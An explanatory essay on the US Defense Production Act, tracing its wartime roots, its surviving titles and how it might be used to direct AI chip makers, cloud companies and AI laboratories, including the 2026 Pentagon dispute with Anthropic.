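After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Congress restored much of the WPB's authority in the Defense Production Act, signed on September 8. Three of the act's seven titles remain.

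Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President put an order ahead of a company's other work if he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also require any company he finds capable of the work to accept the order, but he cannot use this power on employment contracts. Under Commerce Department regulations, orders rated DX go ahead of those rated DO, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The Pentagon puts DO on most of what it buys, about 300,000 orders a year, and reserves DX for a few programs.

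Because so many orders are rated DO, the rating mainly moves military work ahead of civilian work. When two DO orders conflict, the supplier fills the one due first, even if it arrived later.

Most of the present procedure comes from the WPB, including the way suppliers pass a rating down the chain and the protection from damages for a company that delays other customers to fill a rated order. The maximum penalty for willful disobedience is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Cheating under the Controlled Materials Plan carried the same penalty, but prices have risen almost twentyfold since then.

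The regulations also keep the WPB's rule that a company may refuse an order for something it does not normally supply. The statute has no such exception, so a future administration could try to remove it by rewriting the regulations, without going to Congress.

Title I also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce can tell a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, direct it to take a particular action, or limit how much of a material may go to a given use, much like a wartime allotment. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the President must first find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship for civilian buyers. The statute requires these findings only for control of the general market, so an ordinary rated order does not need them, although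 the Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as conditions on all of Title I.

The government has rarely used its power to allocate goods since the 1950s. In April 2020 it used that power to keep masks, respirators and medical gloves in the country.

### Title III: money for production

Title III lets the government expand an industry with loans, loan guarantees, purchases, promises to buy and subsidies. It also lets the government install its own equipment in a private factory, as the Army did at Harshaw's plant in Cleveland.

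The President must usually first determine that the product is essential to defense and that private industry will not supply enough of it in time. The Congressional Research Service says that Congress must receive notice of loans above $50 million and must pass a law to approve purchases and subsidies above that amount. The President can waive many of these conditions in a national emergency. The act also caps the uncommitted money in the Title III fund at $750 million at the end of a year.

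Congress has sometimes provided much more. It has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act's programs since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in the 2021 pandemic relief law. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion, more than twice as much, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. As a share of the economy, even that request is small compared with what the Defense Plant Corporation and the armed services spent on factories in the 1940s.

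### Title VII: agreements between competitors

One of several powers in Title VII of the act replaces the antitrust immunity that the WPB's chairman could grant by issuing a certificate. Competitors may now make a voluntary agreement, for example to divide production of a scarce part, if the President finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. A company that follows the agreement can use it as a defense against an antitrust suit or a breach-of-contract claim.

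The defense covers only what the agreement allows, so companies cannot use it to fix prices on other products. President Trump made the required finding for weapons in a June 11, 2026 memorandum. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the parts in shortest supply.

Title VII also provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service, a formal version of the WPB's dollar-a-year men. Another section lets the government demand reports and inspect records, which it needs to do to know who makes what.

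### What Congress took out

Congress let the other four titles expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Title II had let the President requisition property, and Titles IV, V and VI had covered prices and wages, labor disputes and credit. Congress formally repealed all four in 2009. The Act's official long title, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*, still mentions requisitioning and wage controls, so a reader who relied on it would overestimate the President's powers.

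Other wartime powers are gone. Congress let the last law for renegotiating excessive profits expire in 1976. The government stopped drafting men in 1973 and so lost the threat it had used against strikers.

The government can still seize private plants in some cases. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 keeps much of section 9 of the 1940 draft law. It lets the President place compulsory orders for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic program. If a company refuses, the government can seize its plant, and the penalties can include prison, as under the 1940 law. A similar law applies when the country is at war or war is imminent.

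The Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, during the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used these laws instead, without a seizure, to keep military orders first in line. But they are narrow, and neither a shortage of a civilian product nor a general wish to control an industry would be grounds for using them.

### The steel seizure case

In 1952 President Truman tested whether he could seize companies without such a law. The steelworkers' union planned to strike on April 9, during the Korean War, after the steel companies refused a pay settlement unless they could also raise prices. The day before, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. As in many wartime seizures, the managers kept their jobs but took orders from the government.

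The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman on June 2. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a President's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the Selective Service Act or of Title II, which was still in force, and said Title II was too slow for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also considered seizure as a way to settle strikes and rejected it.

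Truman's lawyers argued that his power as Commander in Chief let him seize the steel mills to keep troops in the field supplied. Justice Black answered that this power did not let him take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. After the ruling, the workers struck for 53 days.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. Jackson thought a President's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. He put the steel seizure in the last group. As Attorney General in 1941, Jackson had defended the seizure of North American Aviation, and the government quoted him in the steel case. He replied that he would not "bind present judicial judgment by earlier partisan advocacy".

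The ruling forbids a President to take over companies on his own authority to keep them producing, at least when Congress has provided other methods or refused to authorize seizure. It does not stop Congress from authorizing a seizure, and it leaves some doubt about whether a President could seize companies in an emergency that no statute addresses. It is legally easier for the government to direct companies without owning them, because Congress has already authorized rated orders and Title III contracts.

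### Contracts and secrecy

The cost-plus-fixed-fee contract survives in ordinary procurement law. Congress still bans fees that rise with cost, but it now allows a fixed fee of up to 10 percent of the estimated cost, or 15 percent for research, compared with 7 percent during the war. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, continues the contract powers that the Army used for DuPont. During a national emergency, it lets an agency promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks, though the firm can still turn the work down.

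Secrecy law depends on the subject. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their material is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment.

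For most other subjects, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company that accepts a secret contract must get security clearances for its staff and protect the files, as the Manhattan District's contractors did. Research that a company pays for and keeps to itself is normally not subject to these rules. Under a 1951 act, however, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security, even if the government paid for none of the work.

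The table sets the wartime instruments beside their present counterparts.

| Wartime instrument | Present counterpart | Trigger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee contract | Ordinary procurement law | Costs too uncertain for a fixed price | Company must agree; ceiling on the fee |
| Indemnity for DuPont | Public Law 85-804 | National emergency and an unusually hazardous or nuclear risk | An agency must approve it |
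| Priority rating or directive | Defense Production Act, Title I | President deems it necessary or appropriate for national defense | Regulations let a company refuse goods it does not normally supply |
| Allotment of metal | Title I allocation | Same, plus findings of scarcity and hardship to control the civilian market | Rarely used since the 1950s |
| Government-financed plant | Title III | Finding that industry will not supply enough | Money from Congress |
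| Antitrust immunity | Title VII voluntary agreement | Finding of a possible direct threat to defense | Covers only what the agreement allows |
| Compartmentation | Classification rules and the Atomic Energy Act | Government control of the information, or an atomic subject | Most private research is outside |
| Compulsory order and seizure | Selective Service Act, section 18 | Refusal of an order for the armed forces or atomic program | Compensation; no general power over industry |
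| Draft pressure on workers | None | – | Drafting ended in 1973 |

### How presidents have used the act

The act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy, homeland security and emergency preparedness, and presidents of both parties have relied on that definition. Trump used the act during the pandemic to prompt General Motors and other companies to make ventilators, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. Biden used it for fire hoses in 2021 and baby formula in 2022. General Motors had already begun preparing to build ventilators before Trump's order, so its case is poor evidence that the act can force an unwilling company into a new business.

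Recent criticism has been mainly about money. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an increasingly broad idea of national defense. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Experts doubted that this would lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Two weeks later Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) that the latest money was going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

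Grabow's complaint applies best to projects like these, which have only a loose connection to the armed forces. It is weaker against the pandemic spending, since Congress approved the $10 billion. Some members of Congress have also complained that the act was used too little, and urged Trump to invoke it faster in 2020.

Officials can also threaten to use the act, as the Pentagon did in 2026 against the AI laboratory Anthropic. That November the *Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had discussed using the act to press the chip company Nvidia to take back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

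The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the act gives the President no power to choose a company's managers. During the war, the government replaced managers at S. A. Woods only after it had seized the company. But an unnamed official told the *Post* that the act could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would cut its profits. If the account is right, officials wanted to use a lawful power over orders to get something the law does not let them demand. A company could challenge such an order in court, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk penalties. Judges also tend to defer to a President's view of what national defense requires.

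### Reports from AI developers

The act's first major use on AI came through its information power. On October 30, 2023, Biden ordered companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 calculations. They had to share safety test results and describe how they protected the model's weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model and can be copied like any file. In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was about to put the requirement into effect.

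Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 calculations a second, along with very fast connections between the machines. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 calculations, the reporting threshold for models. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's maximum speed, so the same job might take a month.

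In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into a quarterly report. Critics objected that Congress had written the information power to help the government buy weapons and study the industrial base, and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial product. The administration answered that the government needed to know whether the most capable models were available, reliable and secure enough for defense. No court settled the question, because Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never completed the rule.

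The power behind the order remains, and it resembles the WPB's power to require reports under the Production Requirements Plan. A President could again demand similar reports from AI companies without a new law, though the companies could raise the same objection.

### An act that keeps expiring

Congress has always given the act an end date, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. The act lapsed again in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026. A federal funding law that Trump signed on September 2, 2026, moved the date to December 11 (U.S. Congress).

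A lapse would not free companies from the orders they already have. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but could arguably keep placing rated orders under open-ended contracts that already carried a rating. The provisions on voluntary agreements and on protection from damages do not expire, and the power to obtain information continues for two years after a lapse.

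The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The bill would raise the ceiling on uncommitted Title III money from $750 million to $2 billion and allow large purchases without separate legislation to approve them. It would also set rules for buying shares in companies and move many decisions from the President to other officials. As of August, no senator had introduced a matching bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed the same five-year extension without the other changes.

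H.R. 7688 would make Title III easier to use but Title I harder, because the President could use priority ratings only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This might not restrain Presidents much, since they have declared dozens of national emergencies since the 1970s. But the ratings would have to address the declared emergency, so a President who wanted to put an AI program's orders first would probably have to declare an emergency that covered it.

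## Directing AI chip makers and cloud companies

Proposals for a state AI project range from signing contracts with private companies to taking them over. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data center companies rather than buy them, and to give the goods they needed the Pentagon's highest priority rating, DX.

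Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government AI project in his essay *Situational Awareness*, published that June. He expected it by 2027 or 2028, because he thought the government would not leave AI far more capable than people to a startup. He thought the companies might join through defense contracts or a joint venture, much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon, though readers often thought he was predicting nationalization.

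Other forecasters thought a single project unlikely and predicted "soft nationalization". They expected the government to respond to growing security worries by adding controls one at a time, such as inspectors inside AI laboratories, permits to buy advanced chips and seats on company boards. It would take full ownership only as a last resort. They argued that the companies were too large and too entangled with the rest of the economy for a buyout to be practical. This forecast is hard to test because the term covers everything from an ordinary contract to a majority shareholding.

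*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS co-written by an Army general, proposes a plan that requires no government ownership. The Army would speed up contracting, send reserve units to help build data centers and power plants, and help companies defend their sites against spies and hackers.

The debate returned to ownership in June 2026, when Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared this to an argument Senator Bernie Sanders had made days earlier. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that a few very rich men should not control it.

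OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, according to estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. If the government bought shares in both laboratories or took them over completely, it would still depend on companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google for computers. Any state AI project would therefore have to buy computing power, build its own or direct the companies that have it.

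The case for directing AI chip makers and cloud companies rests on a comparison with the wartime metals plan. Its claims are each partly true: computing power is scarce, physical and countable, as steel was; a few companies control it; US law can reach those companies; and the government can lawfully put its own orders ahead of their other customers'.

### Whether computing power can be counted like steel

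AI chips are processors built to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The leaders of most major AI companies have said they want more of them than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The shortage may be getting worse, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

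The tightest shortages for AI chips in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make, and in the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world supply of each, but only about 12 percent of the output of advanced processors. A modern planner might control AI chips through memory and packaging alone, much as the WPB controlled weapons programs through three metals. This would still affect other industries, since the same companies make memory for phones and cars, and AI demand drove up prices in those industries in 2025.

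Large AI chips are in some ways easier to count than steel was, because each one is an identifiable object that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI adds up different chip models by converting each into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of a certain kind of arithmetic. A chip that does two and a half times as much as an H100 counts as 2.5.

An agency that allocated computing power in H100-equivalents could give two users the same number and leave one with far more useful capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured the usual way grew 2.6-fold. The WPB had a similar problem with steel plate, which needed its own quotas.

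Unlike metal, chips also become less useful for training advanced models as they age. Epoch AI found that the last of the most advanced models trained on a leading chip typically comes about four years after the chip's release. A government could not stockpile chips and expect them to stay useful for long.

Epoch AI estimates these counts from company disclosures and outside analysts, and it cannot name the owners of a significant minority of the chips. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. The US government could get better figures by using its legal power to demand reports from companies.

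### How few companies control it

Nvidia's chips accounted for more than 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and that Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design (TPUs). By comparison, the 100 largest American contractors of the Second World War together held a similar share of prime contracts.

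A government can deal with five companies directly, without the chain of allotment numbers that the WPB needed to reach thousands of metal users. It may not need to issue an order. Cook reports that Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, 2026, and that Trump said he had "convinced" the board. According to press accounts cited by The Jerusalem Post, Vice President JD Vance also helped get the directors an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat. The directors may have wanted Huang back anyway, so this is only modest evidence of government influence.

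According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, large cloud companies rent some of their chips to customers and use others for their own AI laboratories and for products such as search and advertising, and it is unclear which use is largest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025.

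If the government told Google to free up a million H100-equivalents, Google would decide whether to take them from its customers, its own laboratory or its advertising business. The government could make that decision itself only if it knew what all the machines were being used for. The WPB lacked that kind of knowledge when it tried to allocate metal firm by firm under the Production Requirements Plan.

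### Chips from Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands

Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. American companies design and own most of it, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, chiefly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Two of the three main memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American.

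In the Second World War, a prime contractor could pass a priority rating down to its most remote supplier because nearly all the suppliers were in the United States. Today a rating on an order for AI chips would bind Nvidia, Micron's American plants and the factories TSMC is building in Arizona, but not TSMC in Taiwan. The Pentagon has arrangements with several allies, including the Netherlands, to speed up each other's defense orders, but foreign companies take part voluntarily. Nvidia could ask TSMC to make the government's chips first, and TSMC would have good reason to please such a large customer, but an American court could not punish it for refusing.

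US export controls reduced Huawei's access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, so the Chinese company had to develop its chips through a separate chain of suppliers. Huawei's chips were about 6 percent of those sold in 2025. Washington can therefore stop a Taiwanese factory from serving a customer, but it cannot force the factory to serve one in the same way. It could threaten to cut TSMC off from American equipment, but if it carried out the threat, the United States would lose its own supply of chips.

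The government would be most likely to want a state AI project during a confrontation with China, which is also when chip supplies from Taiwan would be in most danger. The United States lost a critical foreign supply in 1942, when Japan captured the plantations that produced most of its rubber, and the government paid for a synthetic rubber industry to replace them. Replacing the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC would probably take longer, because the government would need foreign machines and skills as well as money. In the meantime, it would have to rely on directing the use of chips already in American data centers, which would keep working.

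### Putting other customers second

The Defense Production Act lets the government put its order for chips or computing time ahead of a company's other work. Customers who lose their place have little claim to compensation from the government. In 1917 the government took a steel company's entire output of plate for the following year. Omnia, which had a contract to buy some of that plate below the market price, lost its expected profit and sued. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed Omnia nothing. A cloud company or AI laboratory that had been counting on chips from Nvidia would probably lose under the same ruling.

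The regulations still let a company refuse an order for something it does not normally supply. Nvidia could not refuse an order for chips on this ground, nor could Microsoft refuse one for computing time. Google might once have refused to supply its TPUs, which it designs mainly for its own data centers, but Anthropic planned to buy a large number of them in 2026. Meta has the best case because it had no cloud division as of early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and could argue that it did not sell computing time. To use Meta's machines, the government would probably need an allocation order instead.

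### A hypothetical order for 400,000 chips

Suppose American chip designers will ship 10 million H100-equivalents next quarter and have already sold all of them. This figure is hypothetical but close to the trend. Five companies, including Huawei, shipped about 4.5 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI finds that sales of new capacity double about every nine months, which implies about 9 million for the third quarter of 2026.

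A government agency now places a rated order for 400,000 chips, each equal to 2.5 H100s in computing power, or 1 million H100-equivalents in all. At $34,000 a chip, the H100's price in 2022, the order would cost $13.6 billion. The chip makers must accept it and deliver within the quarter. The table assumes that they take the same share of chips from every existing customer. The last two columns show a quarterly allocation instead.

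| User | Existing contracts | After the rated order | Claim under allocation | Allotment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI project | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| AI laboratories, including chips that cloud companies buy for them | 3.5 | 3.15 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Cloud companies' own products and other US customers | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Buyers abroad | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Total (millions of H100-equivalents) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

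The rated order would not increase the quarter's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processors about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them with memory about 8 weeks before. A quarter has only 13 weeks, so the government would get chips already in production for other customers. It would have to wait until a later quarter for a different design.

The other customers' contracts stay in force, but their chips arrive late. If output keeps doubling every nine months, chip makers will produce about 2.6 million more H100-equivalents next quarter than this quarter, more than enough to make up the missing million. But they have probably promised much of that increase already, so the delays could continue into later quarters.

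The delay also affects the chip buyers' own customers. A cloud company that receives 10 percent fewer chips may be unable to supply computing time it has promised to an AI laboratory. The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for damages that result, even indirectly, from obeying an order. The cloud company could try to claim that protection, but because the government's order went to the chip maker, a court might have to decide whether the protection covers the cloud company too.

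The government could instead place the rated order with a cloud company for computing time on machines that are already running. It would get the capacity much sooner, but it could displace the laboratories it was counting on to develop its models.

The project would also need electricity. At about 1,000 watts each, 400,000 chips draw 400 megawatts, and the data center housing them would use roughly twice that. *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (Department of the Interior, 2026), a rule published on December 4, sets out how the department will handle rated orders and allocations for energy. During the war, the government gave Hanford first priority for Bonneville's power in much the same way. The project would need buildings as well. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion partly because outside suppliers were late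 in delivering data center capacity.

### Dividing a quarter's supply

Under an allocation, the government would decide how much computing power each group could have, after making the findings the act requires before it can control a civilian market. In the example, users claim 14 million H100-equivalents, but the supply is 10 million. The agency gives the state project 2 million, half as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at the end of 2025. It makes the largest cut in absolute terms to the cloud companies' products and other US customers, from 5 million under contract to 3.7 million.

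The allotment disrupts existing contracts more than the rated order does. A chip maker that has promised 5 million chips to those customers is allowed to deliver only 3.7 million, even if it has more to spare, and it may be unable to deliver the rest next quarter if the next allotment is just as small. A buyer's right to cancel or recover a deposit would depend on its contract. A cloud company that had borrowed to build a data center for those chips would still owe the money.

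Most laboratories would not order chips themselves. They could pass their allotments to the cloud companies they rent from, as tank contractors passed theirs to subcontractors. Each cloud company would then have to reserve the new machines for the laboratory whose allotment it had used. Laboratories would have the same reason to exaggerate their needs as the wartime agencies did. The agency would also struggle to separate the state project from the laboratories if the laboratories were doing the project's work.

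The comparison with steel is weakest because a chip keeps computing for years, while a shipyard uses up its steel. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and sales followed the trend, it would have had about 42 million by the end of September 2026. Allocating one quarter's new chips would leave all of these with their current owners. To gain control within months, the government would have to allocate computing time as well. The act covers services and facilities, but the WPB's experience with metal would be of limited help, because a cloud company can move computing time between users in minutes.

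### What has changed since 1943

Money gives the government much less influence over companies now than it did during the war, when public funds paid for about two thirds of the expansion of industrial plant. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together expected to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). To pay for two thirds of that investment, the government would need about $550 billion a year, more than half of the roughly $1 trillion the United States is spending on defense this fiscal year. The Pentagon's 2027 request under the Defense Production Act was less than 6 percent of that $550 billion.

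The Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in today's prices. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the four companies spend $35 billion about every 15 days. A government that wanted a share of what they are building would only have to pay for the chips or computing time it took, not match their spending.

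But the companies are investing because they expect to sell to other customers. If the government often took their capacity, they might build less, or build abroad. During the war, the Defense Plant Corporation removed that worry by paying for the factories. Today's companies are also less able to absorb a shock than one might expect from their size. All five except Microsoft spent more on capital investments in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and some are borrowing to cover the difference.

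Some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, whereas wartime steel mills did not build the tanks that used their plate. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, competes with Anthropic. If the government told Google to give up capacity, Google would have a reason to cut a rival's rentals before its own research. Google could also be a candidate to run the state project and advise on how to divide the chips. The WPB barred its dollar-a-year executives from ruling on their own companies' affairs, but a similar rule today might exclude most of the people who understand large AI data centers.

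The United States has broadly controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to a chip that Nvidia sold in China, and loosened them later that year. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued another rule to close a loophole, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). Chip makers have kept their shareholders and profits throughout, while officials have decided which foreign customers they could serve. The WPB had to build much of its system in 1943, during the war, but the Commerce Department already has rules for AI chips and officials who know the industry.

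Those officials have mostly had practice at refusing sales, which takes less information than dividing a supply among competing users. Even refusal has worked imperfectly. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Controls on physical chips also do not determine who uses them, because Chinese companies can already rent chips in other countries. A domestic allocation would have the same problem unless the government also checked which customers were using each data center.

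## Directing AI laboratories

A government that controlled every American data center would still need people who knew how to train the models. Most of them work for a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anyone who thinks the government could direct these laboratories as the Army directed DuPont has to accept six premises:

- The state can specify the task.
- The companies will consent, or the state can compel them.
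- Their key staff will stay.
- Officials can judge the work.
- The state can keep secrets about a product that the companies sell to the public.
- The state can make rivals pool their results.

Two events in 2026 tested these premises. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the military use of its Claude models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, asked laboratories to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption.

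### Whether the state can specify the task

The government could tell DuPont a great deal about making plutonium, because it had paid the Chicago scientists who worked out the process. The AI laboratories did their own research, mostly with investors' money, and the results are in their files and their employees' heads. A state AI project would have to get that kind of knowledge from the companies.

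Drawing on a few years of technical work at a leading laboratory, the blogger jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that such laboratories have no recipe to hand over. Researchers often cannot explain why one training run succeeded and another disappointed, and the goal changes whenever a competitor improves. On this view, officials could not describe the model they wanted precisely enough to order it.

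But Groves also ordered things that nobody yet knew how to make. Under a cost-plus contract like those at Y-12, the government could repay a laboratory's costs and ask for its best model every few months. This would work with a willing company, but an unwilling one could answer a vague order with a mediocre model, and officials would struggle to prove that it had held back.

A demand to remove something is easier to write. The Pentagon needed only three words, "any lawful use", to describe what it wanted its AI contracts to allow. But changing the contract would not have changed the model. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the court that heard the dispute noted that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove those refusals.

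Anthropic could try to refuse a rated order for such a model, arguing that it does not normally supply one. The government could answer that the company regularly retrains its models and has already loosened its rules for national security customers. No court has decided the question.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's looser rules for national security work still prohibited two uses of Claude, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to include the "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which describes the court's opinion. Officials also threatened to use the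 Defense Production Act to make the company change its terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day Hegseth publicly told the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts if its products could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

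The government argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, said that military control belonged to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington appeal, said that a company embedded in military systems could not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic replied that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views on AI safety. It also noted that the Pentagon called Claude a risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

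The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the government's measures that month. In August she ruled for Anthropic and called the label "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

On April 8, by contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other label, which the Pentagon had issued under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The war with Iran had begun the day after Hegseth's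 deadline.

On September 25 the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish the company for favoring AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

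On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, because he no longer needs evidence that a supplier is hostile (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, since it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the system it uses to analyze intelligence and find targets.

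### What the Pentagon could and could not compel

The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. If it had, it would have faced another legal problem. The regulations let a company turn down a rated order from a buyer who will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were among those terms.

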